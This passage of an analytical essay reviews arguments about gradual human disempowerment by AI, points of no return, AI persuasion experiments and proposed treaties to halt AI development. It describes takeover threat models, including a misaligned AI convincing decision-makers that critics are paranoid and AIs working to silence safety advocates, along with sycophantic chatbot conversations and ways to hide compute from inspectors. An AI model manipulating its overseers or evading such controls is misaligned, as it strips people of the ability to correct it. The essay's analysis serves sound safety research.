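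A government can reverse a fall in wages through taxes, subsidies or regulation, and a change in where its tax revenue comes from is also reversible. Losing the power to strike is more serious, since workers can't get it back by striking. But they can still vote for a government that requires companies to employ people or gives every citizen a share in the companies. As long as officials carry out the results of elections, people can regain much of their influence this way.

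Elections stop giving people influence when the state can ignore the results and get away with it. Today a president who won't leave office needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and clerks to go along with him, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems that answer to him do those jobs, he doesn't need to persuade anybody. At that point, gradual dependence on AI also starts to look like an ordinary seizure of power by a person.

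A country could also become unable to function without its AI. Suppose AI runs the power grid, the engineers who used to run it have retired, and training replacements takes five years. The government can still remove the AI, but only after relying on it for another five years, and only if neither the AI nor its supplier interferes. If farming, hospitals and the factories that make spare parts depend on AI in the same way, the government has to replace everything at once, with very few people who know how. The country passes its point of no return when rebuilding would take longer than it can count on cooperation from whoever controls the systems.

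So the irreversible step probably comes quite late, well after wages have fallen, which is more hopeful than it sounds in the paper. But workers have the most bargaining power early on, before they have much reason to use it. By the time most of them are angry, voting may be the only influence they have left.

Mowshowitz separates the time when people die from the time when they are "drawing dead", a poker term for a player who can't win whatever card comes next. He quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who in early 2025 expected human extinction in 10 to 20 years because robotics is difficult. Dalrymple expected an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, in only one to five years. If both estimates were right, people would survive for five to 19 years after irrecoverably losing control.

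Mowshowitz found this plausible and added that the point of no return might already have passed. Once DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released its R1 model for anyone to download, people might have had no way out that they were "plausibly willing to take". This is a very weak test for a point of no return, because it requires only a lack of political will, which can recover.

### Critch's account of industrial displacement

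In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch estimated a 50% chance that people will survive the first few AGI systems but then gradually cede control of the Earth to AI, until pollution, exhausted resources or war kills them. He put 35% on people losing control of one of those first systems and dying out as a result, and gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI.

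| | Loss of control of an early AGI | Gradual industrial displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 35% | 50% |
| Part of it in the main period | 28% before 2030 | 40% in 2030–2040 |
| Last deaths, if it happens in that period | Before 2040 | 2040–2050 |

The 50% is a share of all possible futures. Critch thinks people survive the first AGI systems in 65% of futures, so his estimates imply that industrial displacement kills everyone in about 77% of those. He distinguishes the moment that would "seal our fate" from the deaths that follow, much as Kokotajlo does.

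Critch separates the industries that together can build and maintain machines (mining, construction, manufacturing, power and freight) from those that serve people, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. Once AI can do all the work in the first group, those industries can grow by trading with each other, without human workers or customers. The industries that serve people shrink in comparison and eventually lose the land, energy and clean air they depend on.

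Critch expects 1% to 10% of humanity to tolerate this loss of influence, and to grow more powerful as a result until AI replaces them too. Some would tolerate it because they care only about their own goals or their own group, others because they don't look far ahead, dislike humanity, or regard AI as humanity's children. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, could accept human extinction for the sake of something else.

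Critch's colleagues are not a random sample, and people say things in conversation that they wouldn't act on. Even if a small group accepts extinction, it doesn't follow that the rest of the world would fail to stop it. By Critch's own estimate, at least 90% of people would object. At the start, they would own most of the wealth and run nearly every government. The minority could win only if its members got rich too fast for the majority to tax or outlaw them, or if the majority noticed too late. Critch offers the 50% as a personal forecast and doesn't derive it from a model.

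He proposes strengthening the industries that serve people, so that profitable companies have a reason to lobby for keeping people alive. He co-founded a health company partly for this purpose. The idea is sensible for the next few years, but the industries' influence may not last. American health care makes up about 18% of the country's economy. If it stayed the same size while everything else grew twentyfold, it would make up about 1%, and its lobbyists would compete with those of much richer industries.

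### Owners and their property

The fullest published objection to gradual disempowerment is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes sympathetic to parts of the paper it criticizes. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humans would still receive income as owners of the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition from newly built copies would push those wages down to the cost of running a computer, and governments could tax whatever was left.

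Competition doesn't obviously force people to give their property away. An owner can let an AI manage her money without ever checking its work, and she will do as well as someone who lets an AI own the money outright. On this view, AI would concentrate wealth among a few people, which is bad for everyone else but doesn't disempower humanity.

How fast AI systems could accumulate their own wealth also matters. Suppose they somehow control 1% of the world's wealth for their own purposes, and their wealth grows by 15% a year while people's grows by 5%, because people spend much of what they earn. The AI systems would hold half of the world's wealth after about 50 years, or after about 21 if their wealth grew by 30% a year. Either way, governments would have a long time to notice this wealth and tax it.

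David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership would protect people so well. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he imagined a small group of humans who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times bigger than today's. They would produce nothing and decide nothing, so it isn't clear that anyone would keep respecting their property rights. He compared them to kings who once owned everything and had absolute power, but whose successors became figureheads. He also said that this outcome was not inevitable, since keeping people alive would be very cheap.

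The comparison with kings supports both sides. European monarchs lost their power to other people who wanted it, but many kept palaces and large incomes for generations. Pensioners today live off property and taxes without working, and nobody takes their money. But they can vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. An AI system that runs a company has no such reason to protect them.

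Mowshowitz goes further and thinks that many AI systems won't have an owner in any meaningful sense. He expects people to set them free to pursue a goal because an AI that acts alone gets more done than one that waits for approval. This was his main reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected lasting checks and balances and argued that AI systems in different countries were unlikely to collude against humanity, just as rich people don't all collude against the poor. Mowshowitz pointed out that the paper's argument doesn't depend on collusion, because competition between AI systems is enough to push people aside.

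He is right about what the paper claims. His point about ownership is weaker, because an AI that acts without approval can still have an owner who collects the profits. The law generally doesn't let software own property. A person could agree to hold property on an AI's behalf, but courts could refuse to recognise the arrangement. If ownership fails, it will more likely fail as Duvenaud describes, with owners keeping legal title but no longer able to tell what their companies are doing.

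Cowen also asked when humans were ever in control. Most people have never had much say over the economy or the state, and a theory about losing influence shouldn't assume otherwise. But when a government failed badly enough, people could replace it if enough of them acted together, and AI might take away that power.

### Votes and honest advisers

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a type of company through which AI agents could act and be held liable, answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true at the start of the process, and it is the main reason to think the early steps are reversible. But it doesn't answer the claim that votes count for less once the state no longer needs the voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the vote, among other things, to weaken.

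Advice from AI might help people keep their influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies, a few dozen people in all, could lose their power if alignment works. It argues that each could ask a superintelligent assistant whether the current course leads to disaster and get a truthful answer. They would all want to avoid disaster, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them. Its rough guess is that disempowerment of all humans despite working alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

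This argument is strong for the few dozen but much weaker for everybody else, because an honest assistant can tell a redundant worker that she is losing her influence but can't give it back. Even leaders don't always act on problems they know about. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades. An AI that warns a president about 2040 may also tell him, truthfully, that he will lose the 2028 election if he slows down.

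The notes also attempt the best case for the other side, which the author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are split among several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Many users don't want to hear that they are giving up too much control, so companies sell them AI that plays down the danger. People who profit from handing decisions to AI adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that AI deserves to pursue its own goals or that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years. Careful people still buy honest AI, but they use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's resources shrinks.

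In that story, users ask the AI to reassure them, and it does. Whether this is a failure of alignment depends partly on the definition. The AI is aligned in the sense used so far, because it follows its users' immediate wishes. A more demanding standard would require it to insist on telling users what they would want to know after careful thought, and companies would have to choose to build an AI that does this.

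Another objection in the notes is that people could deal with the problem as it emerges, and I think this deserves more attention than the argument about ownership. A sudden takeover leaves no time to respond, but people could study gradual disempowerment as it happened, with the help of better AI. Millions of AI systems might also spend those years improving alignment, so the halfway state where AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power might not last.

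Mowshowitz agrees that asking an aligned, very capable AI to solve gradual disempowerment could work, though he wouldn't want it as the main plan. He worries that some steps can't be undone. For example, once a company has released the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make it work), nobody can collect all the copies. Other measures take a long time. So people can safely wait only if they can recognise the irreversible steps in advance, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

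### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out most of what people do when a technology hurts them. The feedback loops it describes all make things worse, but he expects others to counteract them as workers organise, voters punish governments, and rival movements form for and against AI. The path could branch or reverse, and he thinks it is unlikely to be the same everywhere, because the European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly.

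Not all of Jedlička's historical examples support his argument. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Jedlička admits that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. The British government put both down with troops, and the textile machines stayed. After the Swing Riots, however, many farmers gave up their threshing machines, which didn't return on the old scale for years, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé. Jedlička also cites the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike. The studios couldn't get scripts without the writers, who won limits on how studios could use AI after almost five months.

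The writers won while the studios still needed them, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Resistance is most likely to work early. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a security apparatus equipped with AI would later be able to contain a revolt. Jedlička is right that they cover only briefly the years before that, when the outcome is still open.

States have also reversed course against the interests of profitable industries. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833 although slave owners were rich and well represented in Parliament, and it paid them £20 million to get the law through. American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911. But in both cases the government could carry out its decision without the industry's help, and the country could manage without what the industry had been doing.

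Jedlička also describes lock-in, which makes early choices hard to undo. Britain set a standard railway gauge by law in 1846, and railways still use it. He thinks early decisions about AI could last in the same way. Lock-in would make the reversals he hopes for harder, but it could also preserve early rules, such as a requirement that a person sign certain decisions, long after companies would prefer to drop them.

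### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The first step of the chain would show up in wages and jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers' share of income in the nonfarm business sector was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That fits the chain, but the share has been falling since about 2000, long before companies could replace workers with chatbots. It is also far above the 10% in the invented example, and at this level workers can still bring the economy to a halt.

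Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a clearer sign of AI's effect among young people. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. The young people affected have lost some bargaining power with employers, but they can still vote. In the long run, the bigger risk may be a loss of expertise, because a company that hires no junior programmers now will have few senior ones in ten years who can check its AI's code.

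Economic growth also depends on AI, though so far mostly on investment in it. The IMF found that AI investment is supporting the world economy, so a government that stopped the building of data centres would harm its economy within months. That gives the companies a good argument against any limit, as in Kokotajlo's example. But depending on this investment is much less of a problem than depending on what the AI does, because a country can replace data centre construction with other construction more easily than it can replace a system that runs its hospitals.

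Delegation has gone furthest at the AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models for the ratings, and people still supervise the work. OpenAI said the same month that it had an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

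These figures measure work, but influence depends on decisions. A director whose staff write every report still runs the organisation if she can tell a good report from a bad one and can fire the people who write them. There is some evidence that researchers can still tell good AI work from bad. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on the questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. For the point of no return, it matters whether Anthropic could take back the 26%. It probably could today, but it would fall behind its rivals, and the higher the percentage, the further behind it would fall.

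The most direct evidence about people handing over their judgement to AI comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, and in others it wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

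Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common in discussions of relationships and personal life. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 severe cases. The potential for harm seemed to increase over time. Users also rated these conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains its AI on user approval has a reason to produce more of them. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what people did next. Someone who lets a chatbot write to his girlfriend has given up a little control over his own life, but he can still vote against the interests of the company that made it.

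## Losing influence through persuasion and sidelined critics

Kokotajlo was more worried about AI that people would use deliberately to change others' beliefs, which nobody had set out to do in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he argued that better persuasion technology could make societies worse at noticing and solving problems, including dangerous AI. He thought the tools would improve gradually and people's defences would improve too, so public judgement would become somewhat worse but the world wouldn't go insane. He gave a 5% chance that this problem would turn out to matter more than alignment.

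A month later, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he described a route that requires even less AI capability. A misaligned system, or a developer who dismisses the danger, could win simply because the people in charge keep ignoring the critics. Neither route requires AI that can run an economy or fight a war.

### How better persuasion could damage shared judgement

Kokotajlo's examples went beyond chatbots. They included software that analyses audiences to improve propaganda, feeds and search engines that choose what people see, and "coaches" that tell a user what to say to win somebody over. He also considered drugs that make people suggestible. Propagandists in the past learned what worked slowly and from poor evidence, but a system with access to millions of conversations could find out which arguments succeed with which people.

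Kokotajlo expected people to use these tools on themselves. A political or religious movement wouldn't have to trick its members, because many would gladly choose a feed or chatbot that made them more faithful. The movement could also use the tools to recruit outsiders. Because big movements have more money and data, he predicted fewer and stronger ideologies. A reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo accepted that this could be the better version of the argument.

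Anyone trying to warn a government about AI would then have to compete for the attention of politicians who already belong to one of these camps. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo added that the people working on AI risk might fall out with one another or get worse at finding the truth.

For this to end in a point of no return, several things have to happen:

1. AI changes minds more effectively than the campaigners and advertisers it competes with.
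2. The changes last, or somebody keeps renewing them.
3. Some factions get much better tools than others, or every faction uses them to make its own members harder to persuade.
4. People's judgement gets worse, because falsehoods gain more from the tools than corrections do.
5. Governments and AI companies stop responding to good evidence about AI risk, and don't recover in time.

Researchers have strong evidence that AI can change minds in a conversation, and some evidence about how long the changes last and whether falsehoods have an advantage. The last item on the list is the one that would make the loss of influence irreversible, and it is the hardest to test because nobody can run an experiment on a whole government.

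Kokotajlo considered whether the side that was right would win more often if every side had excellent argument-making software. He thought this unlikely, because two decades of widespread internet use didn't seem to have had that effect. This is fairly weak evidence, since the internet changed who could publish and what people saw much more than it changed the quality of anyone's arguments.

### AI against expert persuaders

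In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points relative to a control group. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

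Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. The researchers estimated that a model using the best combination of methods would shift opinions by about 16 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first.

One of their results goes against Kokotajlo's expectation that the largest movements would have the best tools. The researchers had a small open model write a dozen replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. A small group could do the same with little computing power, which makes it less likely that one faction will monopolise good persuasion tools. Every faction could still use them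 to harden its own members' views.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living, which the 2025 experiments hadn't done. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks), ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three about political opinions, participants chatted by text about one of ten British policies, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

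The experts had good reason to try hard, since the best in each group won up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
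| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance. Across the experiments with the public and the debaters, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

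The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The result may therefore not apply to a minister who has a week to consider one briefing from each side. The participants were also talking to strangers, and people may listen more to a friend or a doctor.

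In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong, which is more worrying for public judgement. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to rely on information. But telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and a developer could reduce them without losing much persuasive power.

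### From a study to public opinion

Most of the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the political experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave participants from the charity experiment another £1, those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more.

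In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would be left after five months, but in the later work about 15% of the AI's effect lasted at least that long. The two projects used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change may be fairly durable.

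A campaign also has to get people to talk to its AI. If one voter in ten had a conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 experiments, average opinion would shift by 1.3 points at first, and 0.2 points of that shift would remain some months later. If a rival campaign reached as many people with an equally good AI, much of that shift would cancel out.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates the cost of winning votes with a chatbot. Advertising the chatbot on Meta's platforms and running the model cost $3.68 per conversation. If these conversations persuaded people as well as those in the paper's surveys did, each vote would cost about $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. A party that needed 50,000 votes would spend about $3.7 million instead of $5 million, but it would have to find a million people willing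 to chat, which is much harder than showing people an advert.

Changing opinions is also different from getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. The models raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

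That fits Kokotajlo's idea that movements would use persuasion tools on their own members. A movement doesn't need to convert the country if it can get more of its supporters to write to politicians, give money and vote in primaries. But signing a petition is easy, and these participants were paid to have the conversation.

The biggest gap in this evidence is the effect of repeated conversations. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether many small effects add up or people get used to them. Kokotajlo later thought that the best persuasion tools might never be chatbots. If he was right and feeds matter more, experiments with single conversations could miss most of the danger.

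### Whether AI can also correct false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in either direction, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference.

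Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it nearly as effective at refuting them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Developers can therefore give the truth an advantage if they want to. This is less reassuring when the developer is a party to the argument, as it would be in a dispute about the safety of its own products.

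The damage was also reversible. After the participants learned that the model had misled them, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and in the first experiment their belief fell to almost 6 points below its starting level. However, the researchers had arranged the correction, and the participants stayed to read it. A committed member of a movement who uses a chatbot chosen for its loyalty might never have such a conversation.

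These conspiracy theories were mostly old, with plenty of published evidence against them. A dispute over whether a new AI system is dangerous would be more like breaking news. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI on breaking news, within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 people, a conversation with a model reduced belief in a conspiracy theory about the event by about 7 points compared with a conversation on another topic. It also worked better than a list of the known facts.

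The evidence for wider benefits was mixed. People whose beliefs the model had challenged after the first attack on Trump were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of the second attack two months later. But a similar follow-up after Kirk's death found no effect on beliefs about a new mass shooting.

When few facts were available about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied more on urging people not to jump to conclusions. That is good advice after a shooting, but a company that wanted to avoid new AI safeguards could give the same advice and sound just as reasonable.

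In the experiments so far, most effects fade and people accept corrections, so a permanent loss of judgement looks less likely than a temporary one. A temporary loss could still be enough to pass the point of no return if it lasted until AI systems were too powerful to correct.

### Keeping the critics ignored

Suppose a company uses a safety method that doesn't work, and its new system ends up with aims that nobody intended. Some outside researchers ask for more safeguards. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the system only has to convince the people in charge that the method worked and that the researchers are paranoid. Kokotajlo expected plenty of respected people to be saying this already, so the AI would just have to support them. After that, its position would improve with time.

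AI persuasion could cause this loss of influence even if the AI isn't misaligned. Kokotajlo also imagined a company or government project that dismissed AI risk and used its latest AI to win the argument. The project would need to persuade only the few dozen people who could delay a release, not the public.

This argument needs evidence that the flaw stays hidden, that persuasion decides what those few dozen people do, and that they keep ignoring the critics for long enough. The experiments address only the claim about persuasion, and not very directly, because their participants were ordinary adults giving opinions on public policy, not managers deciding whether to release a product. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, so expertise may offer a little protection.

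Managers may not need much persuading, because they have money and reputation at stake and would like to believe that their system is safe. OpenAI staff mistakenly let a security test continue after the alert on 27 June 2026, without any AI persuading them to. This supports Kokotajlo's view that little persuasion is needed, but it also means that AI persuasion explains less of the loss of human influence.

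The plausibility of this route depends heavily on how long the critics must stay ignored. In OpenAI's case, staff had to change their minds within a month. Suppose each year brings a 20% chance of an accident or leak that forces the people in charge to listen. The chance of no such event is 80% over one year but only 33% over five. The route is therefore much more plausible if AI is improving fast, or if its failures are hard to notice.

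Kokotajlo thought that several misaligned AIs might all want to silence safety advocates while competing with each other, much as European empires conquered other peoples while fighting among themselves. But an AI could also gain by exposing a rival, and companies would pay for a system that found faults in a competitor's product. His comparison shows that rivalry doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that the rivals would work together.

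### The critics since 2020

Kokotajlo's description of the opposition as a tiny group who write blog posts was fair in 2020 but no longer is. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Both surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face.

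Most of these people don't share Kokotajlo's fear. Those who told Pew that AI posed a high risk to society most often worried that it would weaken human skills and relationships. A politician could answer that worry with rules about schools and children's apps without doing anything about alignment. Agreeing with a pollster is also easy, and perhaps few people would change their vote over AI.

The critics have gained powerful readers too. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of possible AI takeover that Kokotajlo and several colleagues had published the month before. Vance took the subject seriously but doubted that the United States could risk pausing if China didn't. Kokotajlo's 2020 argument was about officials who ignore the critics, whereas Vance had listened to them but was held back by competition with China.

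Political money has grown on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025 a group of investors and technology executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation. It reported raising $125 million that year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. On these figures alone, Leading the Future had about six times as much. Anthropic is itself an AI company and could stop giving if its interests changed.

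The critics have clearly not been sidelined in the way Kokotajlo feared, since nobody spends that much to defeat people who have no chance of being heard. Since the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress and the head of a leading AI company have also made some of their arguments. But the critics now face an organised and wealthy opposition that hardly existed in 2020.

Greater awareness has probably given critics some influence, especially over what companies disclose and how they monitor their own systems. But they may not have more influence overall, because influence also depends on what they could still achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2020 they had a 5% chance of winning a limit on AI that would have cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, for an expected reduction of 0.5 points. If they now have a 20% chance of winning the same limit, but it comes so late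 that it would cut the risk by only 2 points, the expected reduction is 0.4 points. Their influence would then be slightly lower than in 2020, even though they would be four times as likely to win.

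## Losing the ability to stop AI development

Powerful people may understand the danger of AI and still be unable to stop it. In Kokotajlo's first example in *The date of AI Takeover*, a developer keeps a superhuman system locked up because nobody can align it. The developer understands the danger but doesn't have enough time to convince its rivals before they release their own versions. It could oppose those versions only with its own system, which is also unaligned. Kokotajlo thought people had already lost by this stage, even if the released systems then took years to conquer the world.

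Suppose a developer's rivals are six months behind, and persuading them to hold back would take two years. To finish in time, the developer would have to start 18 months before its own system is ready. If it starts only once the system is ready and it has decided to keep it locked up, it has already passed its point of no return, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

The situation may be less hopeless than Kokotajlo suggests, because the developer could show the locked-up system to its rivals, or to a government with authority over them, as evidence of the danger. A frightening demonstration might cut the two years to two months, which would still leave the developer four months in which to start. The rivals might also discover the danger in their own tests. The example is most convincing when some rivals are beyond the reach of any government that would listen, or trust their own safety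 methods too much.

### What a halt needs

Halting AI development requires everyone who could build the dangerous system to stop, which is easier when there are few of them. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all five agree is 59%. With 20 developers it is 12%. In practice the decisions are linked, since one government can order several companies to stop at once. The number of governments that have to agree may therefore matter more than the number of companies.

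Countries that agree to stop AI development also need to be able to catch cheats. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, and all three went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

Test-ban talks began in 1958 and made little progress for years. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides, negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963. So how long an agreement takes depends on how worried the leaders are and on whether somebody has already worked out the details.

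Finally, governments have to be willing to punish violators, including powerful ones, because a satellite photograph of a forbidden data centre is useless if nobody acts on it.

### A proposal for an enforceable halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, has drafted a treaty intended to meet all these requirements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those using more than 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover the training of models similar to some that existed in 2025, though people could keep using existing models.

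Inspectors would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and watch how their owners use them. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, all 16 together would need about two years to reach the banned amount.

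The treaty would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that if governments control only computing power, AI can still improve through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal most violations. Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting the violator's project.

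Stopping AI development is more practical than it sounds because so few companies supply the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the memory the processors need. If tracking the chips failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

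Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead and create powers that governments could abuse. They also admit that there was no political will for it in 2025. They accept these drawbacks because they think smaller measures would gain too little time. If only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. A halt by both countries without the rest of the world might gain a couple of years.

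Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. Existing chips would stay in their data centres, so a country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about three hours. A run a thousand times larger would take almost four months, which would give other countries some time to react. Nobody knows how large a run a dangerous system would require.

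### How a halt gets harder to enforce

A fixed limit on training compute also becomes weaker each year, because more efficient methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models released up to 2023, that the computing power needed halves about every eight months. Scher and colleagues use that work to estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. With Ho's uncertainty range of five to 14 months per halving, the same drop could take about four to twelve years.

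Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh on its own. AI may now be speeding up the search for such improvements. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If efficiency also improved twice as fast, the six years would become about three.

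This matters because small sites are much harder to find. The table below compares the treaty's limit with a limit of 10^27 operations, which two other proposals use. The times again assume that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, and the last column comes from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size of hidden site, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations | How hard the site is to find |
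|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Satellites can usually find it if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 4 months | 317 years | It fits in a 12-metre container |

With the higher limit, inspectors mainly have to worry about large sites. The lower limit covers more of the systems that might be dangerous, but somebody could break the treaty using chips in a shipping container, so governments have to know where the chips are and can't just look for buildings.

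Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each, although smaller companies are probably using most of the missing chips for ordinary work.

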